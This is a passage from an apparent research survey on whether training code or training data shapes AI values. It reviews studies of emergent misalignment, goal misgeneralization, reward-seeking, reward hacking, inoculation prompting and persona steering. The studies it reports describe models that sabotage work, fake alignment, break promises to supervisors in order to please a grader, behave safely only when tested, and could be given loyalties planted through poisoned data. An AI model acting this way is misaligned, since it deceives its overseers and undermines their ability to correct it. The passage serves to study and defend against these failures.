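So a short description can specify a complicated ability. But the researchers got the 2,000 numbers from examples rather than writing them by hand, so the numbers count as data. They trained the large network on digits for several steps, fitted the small network to the resulting weights, used the small network to generate new starting weights, and repeated the process. When they used the same starting weights for pictures of clothing, the network learned slightly more slowly than one with random starting weights.

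Genes acquired their content in a similar way. A rat's innate fear of fox urine presumably exists because rats without it were more likely to die. Natural selection therefore resembles an earlier training run, and the genome resembles pretrained weights more than a program written without data. Innate behavior shows that a compact code can contain something like a value, but it doesn't show that a developer could write that code without examples.

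The comparison with evolution has limits. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human evolution is a poor guide to how AI capabilities will grow, partly because each generation of animals loses what it learned when it dies. Unlike evolution, developers can inspect a trained network and reuse what they find, although what they find also depends on the data.

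Values may also be too long to write down. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing our innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. However, a value can be short if the model already has the concepts it refers to. "Tell the truth" is three words, and nearly all of the complexity is in what counts as truth. The main obstacle for training code that starts from random weights is therefore that the model has no concepts for the instruction to refer to, rather than the instruction's length.

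### Why values are harder to improve than capabilities

Developers often improve capabilities without specifying them. Someone who switches the optimizer from Adam to Muon doesn't need to know which additional facts the model will learn. A language model that predicts chemistry texts better has usually learned more chemistry, and the same goes for grammar or chess. A code change that lowers the loss therefore tends to improve many capabilities at once, and the developer can track progress by the loss alone.

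Pretraining loss is a much better measure of how well a model predicts text than of its values. A lower loss means better predictions of all kinds of text, including doctors' advice and con artists' letters. The model gets better at imitating both, and nothing in the loss favors one over the other.

The examples in post-training usually favor some kinds of conduct, but they may fit several dispositions equally well. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on 1,000 conversations in which the true answer always pleased the customer. One model might learn to tell the truth and another to please people. If both give the recorded replies the same probabilities, their losses are identical. The models would differ only when the true answer is unwelcome, as when a customer hopes the warranty covers water damage and it doesn't.

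This asymmetry between capabilities and values is an inference from how loss functions work, and no experiment has established it as a general rule. It is also a matter of degree, because capabilities can vary outside the training data too, as Yang and Park's experiment with cities showed. If the shop added enough awkward questions with honest answers to the training data, answering honestly would lower the loss, but the developer would then be using data to specify the value.

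### Same code, different stories about AI

Changing the data while keeping the code the same can shift a model's dispositions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four language models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text from which the researchers had filtered most discussion of AI using a list of terms. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and science fiction. AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

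The researchers then gave the models more than 4,000 scenarios, each with two options. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' official goals or secretly make it preserve the AI's own goals. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before post-training. The artificial documents covered scenarios like those in the "articles" questions, but not like those in the "textbooks" questions.

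| Text about AI | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus stories of bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus stories of good conduct | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same post-training, which included many safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Its average score on seven capability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

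The drop to 9% is much more informative than the initial 45%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model may have had no consistent disposition. The article questions were close to the training documents, but the drop on the textbook questions shows that the effect wasn't limited to such questions. A choice between two written options is a limited test of how a model would act during a long task. The error bars measure variation across eight ways of presenting each question, not across repeated training runs, so they don't show how much the results would vary with the seed.

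Even with these limits, the experiment is a good example of targeting through data. The researchers chose a disposition, added documents describing it, and got a large change in the intended direction. The effect of the stories of bad conduct was less predictable. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model.

Fine-tuning data can also shift values when nobody intends it. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) asked models 550 questions about 11 contested topics and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They fine-tuned the same base models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers. Of the relevant examples they sampled, 72% were neutral in WildChat, while 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

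The models' answers moved toward the views in their training data. In a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. People usually use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions about immigration.

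### When the data leave several dispositions open

The shop's 1,000 conversations don't distinguish telling the truth from pleasing people, so which disposition the model learns depends on the code, the random seed and the model's earlier training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the one the developer intended. A code change that alters inductive bias could make this more or less likely, even if nobody can predict which.

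The best evidence that a model can be given particular values without data that express them comes from emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws and the model started giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues also found it after reinforcement learning, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

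A model trained only on bad medical advice can fit that data by giving bad advice about medicine alone or about everything. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn the narrow solution, but that the broad one is more stable and more efficient.

A small model illustrates how the broad solution can arise. Let the badness of an answer be

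*b* = *u* + *vm*

where *m* is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. The weight *u* makes every answer worse, and *v* makes only medical answers worse. All the training examples are medical and have a badness of 1, so any weights with *u* + *v* = 1 fit them exactly. Gradient descent from zero raises both weights at the same speed and ends at *u* = *v* = ½. Answers to all other questions are now half as bad as the medical ones, although no example taught this.

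If the developer makes the steps for *v* four times as large, training ends at *u* = 1/5 and *v* = 4/5, and less of the badness spreads. The code therefore influences the result, but to use it this way the developer has to know which weight responds to medicine, and in a real network nobody knows that before training. It is much easier to add some ordinary questions with good answers, which push *u* to 0 and *v* to 1.

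The researchers used a related method to get the narrow solution. According to an earlier account of the work, they added a KL penalty that discouraged the model from changing its behavior in other domains. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. The penalty is a line of code, but it requires questions from other domains and an original model whose behavior is worth preserving.

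Before these results came out, researchers asked experts to predict them, and the experts failed. If experts can't predict which of two dispositions a standard training program will favor, a developer can hardly choose a program to get one of them.

### Changing only the fine-tuning code

A few experiments have tested whether changes in code alone affect how far misalignment spreads. The clearest positive result compares two methods of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a layer's original grid of weights *W* alone and uses

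*W* + *BA*

where *B* is a tall grid with only *r* columns and *A* is a wide grid with only *r* rows. The number *r* is the adapter's rank. For a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, an adapter of rank 32 has 320,000 adjustable numbers, while *W* has 25 million.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code produced broad misalignment with rank-32 LoRA but not with full fine-tuning, which used the same data and starting weights. Among the LoRA runs, the effect also depended on the rank and the learning rate. A developer who changed only the fine-tuning method could therefore get a model that behaves quite differently on unrelated questions.

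This is good evidence that training code can influence something like values, but the effect may not go in the same direction elsewhere. In earlier studies, full fine-tuning usually caused broad misalignment, and the paper presents its result as an exception. The insecure programs came from the dataset and the model's ideas of villainy came from pretraining, so the training code didn't supply the bad conduct.

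In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect from the learning-rate schedule, which determines how the step size changes during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with five schedules, including smooth declines and repeated rises and falls. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better conduct on other questions than the other, which would suggest that its schedule had led to a different and less harmful solution.

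The differences they found were small and shrank as they sampled more answers, as one would expect from noise. Lower loss on the bad advice usually went with more misalignment elsewhere. But they tested only one model and one dataset, and used only LoRA. The schedule is also one of the milder things to change. In pretraining, changes to the learning rate didn't prevent relative generalization invariance, whereas switching from SGD to Muon changed which features small networks relied on. A different optimizer or kind of adapter might still lead to a better-aligned solution.

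Bhatia's team found larger differences when they changed the loss. They built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer in favor of a position and one against it, and trained models to prefer one side, using the same preference data with each of three common methods. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer about immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO didn't change it.

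The loss functions help explain the differences. PPO includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening this penalty allowed larger changes. DPO also compares the model with its starting point, and most affects answers that were already fairly likely. SimPO has no such comparison, but its training signal fades once the preferred answer scores higher than the rejected one by a set margin.

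In this experiment, the code determined how far the model moved, and the data determined the direction. Swapping the labels made opposition the preferred stance without any change to the code. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes in values as minimal when models are trained on ordinary preference datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar positions. This may understate the changes, since on climate change SimPO raised the probability of support by 0.27, though DPO raised it by only 0.01.

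### What determines where misalignment spreads

The details of the data have at least as much effect as the changes in code that researchers have tried. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of training examples but kept their content. One dataset had a question about favorite music, with the answer "out-of-tune recorder solos". In the new version, the user asked for a function that returns the model's favorite music, and the function returned the same answer. Changing the format lowered the rate of misaligned answers in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

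They could also partly predict which questions would get bad answers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each test question were from its average activations on the training questions. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data tended to get worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best layer in each case, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

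Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. They reject the idea, associated with Wang and colleagues, that fine-tuning switches the model to a different persona. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because a persona could influence some questions more than others. But Li and colleagues also found that removing the internal direction linked to insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice *more* misaligned, so a single "evil" direction can't explain every case.

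Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on bad answers, varying the subject (medicine, finance or sports) separately from the task (advice, tutoring, criticism or summaries). Misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task. A model trained to give bad medical tutoring was thus more likely to give bad finance tutoring than bad medical summaries.

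The same team compared several ways for a student model to learn from a misaligned teacher. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher only supplies the probability it would give each token. Distillation passed on misalignment more strongly, even though the student never trained on the teacher's writing. Changing the other training data while keeping the same teacher changed the amount of misalignment, but the teacher still determined which subjects and tasks were most affected. The training method therefore affected how strong the misalignment was, but its content came from the teacher, which itself counts as data.

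All these measurements are easily disturbed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately, but that most of this effect came from a difference in response length. When the lengths were matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A small difference between two training programs could easily have a similar accidental cause, so it would need to appear on several datasets before anyone relied on it.

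### Choosing a goal is harder than spoiling one

Anyone who wants to give a model a chosen goal has to solve part of the alignment problem, whether their intentions are good or bad. An attacker who plants a loyalty in a model has to be confident that it will hold in new situations. Emergent misalignment helps little with this, because it produces a bad disposition that nobody chose.

If giving models chosen values proves very hard, planted loyalties should be rarer than accidental misalignment. An attacker could also trust a model that seems loyal but has learned some other goal, in which case both the attacker and the developer could lose. The difficulty would offer limited protection, since some attackers might accept a high risk of failure for a small chance of great power.

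An attacker who can add documents to the pretraining data at least has a method that worked for a general disposition in Tice's experiment. An attacker who can change only the optimizer or the adapter has no comparable way to specify whom the model should serve. Such an attacker could more realistically do damage, for example by choosing settings that make the bad examples already in a dataset affect the model's answers to unrelated questions.

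## Can a reward function written as code instil values?

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for the view that what a model learns comes from its data. In pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, a model imitates collected examples, whereas in reinforcement learning it produces its own answers and a reward function scores them. A person can write that function in a few lines of code without using any examples, so anything new the model learns from it would seem to come from the code.

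A reward function written as code can instil values in board games. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random weights and learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, only the rules and the result of each game. It went on to beat the strongest existing programs. But the rules of chess describe everything that matters in the game, and nobody can write a program that does the same for honest medical advice, so a language model has to learn most of what matters there from text first.

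### One update with two answers

Suppose a model can give only two answers to "What is 17 × 6?", 102 and 112. A single weight *w* determines the probability of the right one:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*w*))

At *w* = −1.386, this probability is 20%. The reward function gives 1 for the answer 102 and 0 for anything else.

Policy-gradient methods sample some answers and make the ones with above-average rewards more likely. For each answer, the program subtracts the average reward from the answer's reward and multiplies the difference by how fast the answer's log-probability rises with *w*. It then averages these products, multiplies the average by the learning rate, and adds the result to *w*.

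Say the model generates five answers and one is right. The average reward is 0.2, so the right answer is 0.8 above average and each wrong one is 0.2 below. The log-probability of 102 rises with *w* at a rate of 1 − *p* = 0.8, and the log-probability of 112 falls at a rate of *p* = 0.2. The average product is

[0.8 × 0.8 + 4 × (−0.2) × (−0.2)] / 5 = 0.16

With a learning rate of 1, *w* rises to −1.226, which raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 22.7%. Further updates bring it close to 100%.

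The 0.16 is *p*(1 − *p*). Fine-tuning the model on a written example of the right answer, using log loss, would instead move *w* by 1 − *p*, which is 0.8. The gap grows as the right answer becomes rarer. When *p* is 0.1%, a written example still moves *w* by almost 1, while reinforcement learning moves it by about 0.001 on average, and most batches of five contain no right answer and leave *w* unchanged. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a general version for language models, in which the change in a response's probability is proportional to its current probability. Biologists use similar equations, called replicator dynamics, to describe how variants spread through a population.

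### Teaching mathematics with a short program

The best-known example of a simple reward producing a difficult skill is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek started with its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3, skipped the usual fine-tuning on written answers, and used only rule-based rewards, which checked whether the final answer was correct and the response had the required format. Checking an answer takes little code, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a rule used in its evaluations that extracts the final answer from a marked box, rounds numbers where necessary, and compares the result with the correct answer.

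DeepSeek reported that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The reward function contained no methods for solving the problems. But the questions and their correct answers were data, and DeepSeek-V3 had already trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens of text.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues showed how much the effect of a reward can depend on the pretrained model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding its answers at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random rewards. The researchers think that a detail of the update rule strengthened behaviours Qwen already had, such as working through problems in Python code. Wu and colleagues later found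 signs that many of the test questions were in Qwen's pretraining data. On either explanation, the mathematics can't have come from the reward, because random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct.

Reinforcement learning can still do more than reveal finished skills. Rewarding a rare step can make it common, and the model can then combine that step with others in ways it would hardly ever have tried before. But training a language model with a reward function starts from what pretraining has made likely, for dispositions as well as for mathematics.

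### The coin at the end of the level

A reward function can specify exactly what the developer wants and still produce a model with a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still ran skillfully to the right-hand end and missed it.

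The reward function had no mistake in it. But the training levels, like the shop's 1,000 conversations, fitted a disposition to go for the coin and a disposition to go for the right-hand end equally well. Something in the architecture or the optimizer presumably made running right easier to learn, though nobody had intended that.

Changing the levels solved the problem. The more often the coin appeared in a random place during training, the less often the agent ignored it. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin at random positions in just the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere. The rule that gave 10 points for the coin stayed the same. A program generates these levels, but they count as data because they determine which examples the network learns from.

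### Does reward become the goal?

The CoinRun agent learned to pursue something that correlated with reward. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that this is the normal result, and that we shouldn't expect a model to pursue reward itself. Reward is a number in the update rule, and it makes the computations that led to it more likely in similar situations.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Even if the robot later learns that the button changes its weights, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because thoughts about the button never produced its rewarded actions. Turner argues that if the robot had always worked in a blue room, there would be no more reason to expect it to act for the sake of reward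 than for the sake of blue walls.

Turner describes an exception to this argument in the same essay. If a model already acts on thoughts about reward, and those actions succeed, training strengthens those thoughts. This was very unlikely for a robot that starts from random weights, but a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, tests and graders when reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since said that this makes reward-focused models more likely than the essay assumed, though still not the expected result of ordinary training.

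### Unrewarded traits that spread anyway

Training that selects for reward also selects for whatever tends to accompany it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this as an equation. Give every response a trait score *s*, for example 1 if it adopts a hint from the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let *ω* be the factor by which an update multiplies the response's probability. The average level of the trait, *T*, then changes by

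Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

This is a form of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how traits change under natural selection. The average of *ω* is 1, so the covariance is the average of *ω* × *s* minus the average of *s*. The covariance is positive if responses with the trait become more probable overall, even when the trait didn't cause the reward.

Suppose users include hints when they ask arithmetic questions. A model adopts the hint in half of its responses and does its own calculation in the other half, getting the right answer in 60% of those calculations. The reward depends only on correctness, and one update makes every correct response 10% more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The share of responses that adopt the hint rises from 50% to 55% on questions where the hint is right, and falls to about 48% where it is wrong. If 90% of the hints are right,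 the model adopts hints about 54% of the time after the update. If only 10% are right, it adopts them about 49% of the time. The same reward code can therefore make the model more or less deferential, depending on how often the hints are right.

Soubki and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with hints that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. They measured how much a wrong hint swayed the model's answers, and the equation closely predicted how that influence changed during training. They also ran a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward function was the same in every run, but the trait spread when it was positively correlated with good answers and declined when the correlation was negative.

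A trait that no response has can't spread this way, because its covariance with anything is zero. Language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit applies to traits too rare to appear in the samples. For example, a reward for honest conduct can't strengthen a kind of honesty that never appears in those samples.

### Models that side with their grader

A model can get high reward under any reward function by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model whose goal is to do the task acts the same as one whose goal is to satisfy the grader.

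The researchers separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on artificial documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse. An accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the grader gap for any kind of conduct as

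gap = (rate when the grader favors it) − (rate when the grader favors the opposite)

In both cases, the other authority has the opposite preference to the grader's, so the model has to choose between them.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't complete its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

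| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also grew on harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader when the grader disagreed with users or developers. The model's preferences changed comparatively little in disagreements that didn't involve the grader, so it wasn't just becoming more obedient to authorities in general.

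The team checked the method on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack, meaning to earn high scores in ways the developer didn't intend. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average grader gap on one programming habit from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

The artificial documents may have changed the models in other ways. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents reduced broken promises well below the original rate, perhaps because the documents emphasised honesty so much. In a follow-up, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the team acknowledges that they never broadly compared the models on unrelated tasks before and after this fine-tuning. The trend may also not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December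 2026), vigji tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, but nobody has tested whether that explains the difference.

If the o3 result holds more generally, reward-seeking may be the easiest disposition for a reward function to instill, since it earns reward whatever behavior the function favors. It would be a poor substitute for a value the developer chose. The late version of o3 kept its promises 91% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded honesty, but 13% of the time when they said the opposite.

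### Why variety may not help

In CoinRun, more varied training gave the agent the intended goal, but variety may also lead a model to seek reward instead. The forum post *Physics of RL* explores this possibility with a toy model in which each response comes either from a task-specific habit or from reasoning about what the grader will reward.

Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of tasks in equal amounts. A habit that works only for spreadsheets is directly reinforced by 1% of the training. Reasoning about the grader could be reinforced by all of it, if success in one task makes the model reason this way in others. In the toy model, this kind of reward-seeking can come to dominate even when it starts out very rare, as long as there are enough different tasks, and more variety is needed the rarer it is.

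This argument assumes that reasoning about the grader gives better results on average and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post warns against taking the details seriously. One reader objected that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favor any general skill, including careful and honest problem-solving, so the argument gives a reason why narrow habits may lose out but doesn't show what will replace them.

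In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research try to quantify such arguments. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and test it on several reinforcement-learning setups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Turner's 2022 essay had already raised this possibility, suggesting that training on mazes and on sonnets could both strengthen thoughts about reward, while each would strengthen only its own specific skills.

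The equivalent of moving the coin is also hard to find. The developer would need tasks where trying to get a high score from the grader and doing what the developer intended lead to different actions. But in those tasks, the grader by definition rewards the wrong action, so each update on them makes the problem worse. Højmark's team make the same point in their list of open problems, saying that developers can't reward a model for not trying to get a high reward.

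### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the task in which the model learns it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they trained a model on artificial documents about ways to cheat and used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from the company's own training. The reward function scored only programs, but according to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned.

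The researchers then changed the training prompts to say that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, and cheating still earned the same reward, but most of the other bad conduct disappeared. A model that cheats with permission can submit the same programs and get the same scores as one that cheats against instructions. The difference was in the text around those programs, which is data. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes the general problem as underspecification, because a reward constrains a model's motives even less than its actions.

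It is unclear how reliably learning to cheat leads to broader misalignment. The UK AI Security Institute reproduced the reward hacking with Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models, but the broader misalignment was less consistent. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned. Artificial documents about cheating may therefore be an important part of the original effect.

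Milder forms of spreading may be more common and harder to notice. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested language models in four environments with different loopholes. The models learned to act safely only when a situation looked like a test, to overstate their certainty, to copy text that raised an automatic score, or to change a score field they could access. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common, and a developer who watched only the reward would not have noticed a problem. Some shortcuts also spread through further training.

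### Rewards from written principles

No short rule can check whether a reply is honest, but a language model can read the reply and judge it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) introduced a well-known version of this method. A model reads two responses and a written principle, then chooses the response that fits the principle better. A second model learns from many such choices and supplies the reward.

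The developer chooses the principles in advance, so this is an attempt to target values. It also looks like code, because a principle such as "Prefer the more honest reply" fits on one line and a person can write it without collecting examples. If that line counted as code, code could target honesty.

However, the line has no effect on the reward until a trained model reads it. Swapping the words "honest" and "deceptive" throughout that model's training text, as with Boeing and Airbus, would make the same principle reward deception. In the CoinRun reward function, by contrast, the game's program determines what a coin is, and no training text can change that. Written principles therefore belong with the data, because they are input to a model that learned what honesty means from examples.

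Developers can also supply the situations in which a model practices a value. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on artificial but realistic conversations in areas such as health, science and education. Each conversation tested a trait the researchers had chosen, such as truthfulness, fairness, concern for human welfare or willingness to accept correction. Across more than 50 benchmarks, the trained models did better than a baseline that used the same amount of computing. This is encouraging evidence that chosen traits can extend beyond the training conversations, but both the traits and the situations came from a dataset.

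A grader with good principles can still reward the wrong disposition, because it has access only to the reply and whatever else the developer provides. If a model invents a source and the grader doesn't detect it, the update reinforces the invention along with the rest of the answer, even if the principle is "Never invent a source."

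## Can a training method steer values through concepts the model already has?

Written principles rely on concepts a model has already learned, and training code can use them more directly. For example, some of a model's activations may represent honesty after pretraining, and a developer can find these activations by experiment and then write training code that refers to them.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a concept in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the responses were identical, any difference in activations came from the description. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would. The model therefore had something like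 a general concept of a reckless speaker before anyone fine-tuned it on bad advice. It had already been through both pretraining and instruction training, so the result doesn't show which produced the concept.

Most methods that use concepts a model already has try to prevent it from learning a bad trait rather than teach it a good one. Researchers usually test them on emergent misalignment.

### Staying close to a trusted model

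The simplest method doesn't need to locate any concept. A developer who trusts the original model keeps a copy and penalizes the new model for departing from it:

loss = log loss on the new data + *λ* KL(*q*‖*q*₀)

Here *q* is the new model's probabilities, *q*₀ is the original model's, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) computes the penalty on the fine-tuning data itself, so the method needs no questions from other subjects.

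Suppose the new data always contain a certain token at a certain position, and the original model gave that token a probability of 10%. With *λ* = 0.1, the total loss is lowest when the new model gives it a probability above 99.9%. If the original probability was one in a million, the loss is lowest at only about 69%, and the model would get all ten tokens right in an answer made of ten such tokens about 2% of the time. The penalty depends on how unlikely the new behavior was under the original model, regardless of whether that behavior is malicious or just unfamiliar.

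A related method, LDIFS, penalizes changes in activations instead of outputs:

loss = log loss on the new data + *λ*‖*x* − *x*₀‖²

The vector *x* lists the new model's activations for every token at every fifth layer, and *x*₀ lists the original's.

Apart from code, both methods need only the trusted model. They can preserve its values, good or bad, but they can't add new ones.

### Adding a trait to keep it out

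A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. To compute one for "evil", a developer has the model answer a set of questions twice, once with a prompt telling it to be evil and once with a prompt telling it to be helpful. Another model checks the answers and keeps the questions for which both prompts worked. The vector is the difference between the average activations:

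*e* = (1/*N*) Σ *h*₊(*q*ᵢ) − (1/*N*) Σ *h*₋(*q*ᵢ)

where *h*₊(*q*ᵢ) is the average activation at one layer over the tokens of the evil answer to question *q*ᵢ, and *h*₋(*q*ᵢ) is the same for the helpful answer.

In preventive steering, the program adds this vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning,

*h* ← *h* + *αe*

and stops adding it when training ends. It may seem odd to protect a model from a trait by adding the trait. To see why it can work, let *w* be the amount of evil that comes from the model's own weights, starting at zero, and suppose the training data call for a total of 1. With squared error, the loss is

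(*w* + *α* − 1)²

and training moves *w* to 1 − *α*. Without steering, the model learns the full amount of evil. With *α* = 1, the vector already supplies everything the data call for, so *w* stays at zero. With *α* = 2, *w* falls to −1, and the model ends up less evil than it began. Steering *away* from evil during training should backfire, because *α* = −1 gives *w* = 2.

Experiments partly support this picture. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, its evil score reached 91.7 without steering and 33.3 with it. Before training, the gradient pushed activations toward evil without the steering vector and away from evil with it. Nadaf reports that when Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from a bad persona during fine-tuning, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%, but they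 ran each condition only once.

But the push along this one direction can't be the whole explanation. When Grant and colleagues removed that part of the gradient in a shorter experiment, steering still gave some protection. The evil score was then 43.2, compared with 23.6 for normal steering and about 90 without steering.

Inoculation prompting, which reduced the spread of misconduct in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, adds a prompt instead of the vector. In the main experiment by Grant's team, evil prompts lowered the score about as much as the vector did, but apparently in a different way. The prompts made the evil answers easier to predict, which lowered the model's initial loss on them from 3.70 to 3.36 and left less for the weights to learn. The vector raised the initial loss to 3.97, as expected if it added more evil than the data contained.

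Which method worked better depended on the model. When a model was already very evil, further training with the vector lowered its score by 61 points, while the prompts lowered it by less than one point. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the prompts kept the score to 0.9, while the vector only reduced it to 55.8.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation takes a direction out of the activations instead of adding to it. If *u* is a vector of length 1 that represents the concept, the program replaces each activation vector by

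*h* ← *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*

For example, if *u* = (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). If a concept covers several perpendicular directions, the program subtracts the activation's component along each in turn.

Nadaf removed the reckless-speaker directions from a model's activations while fine-tuning it on narrow bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers to general questions was zero, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% when the same number of random directions were removed. But removing the reckless-speaker directions also kept the model from learning the bad advice in the training data. Removing them from the weight gradients instead of the activations left the rate of misaligned answers at 26.6%.

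Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a more selective penalty. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. By comparing an ordinary model with a deliberately misaligned one, they found 20 features that could make the first model worse and the second one better. They then added this to the loss:

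*λ* Σ max(0, *z*ₖ − *z*ₖ⁰)²

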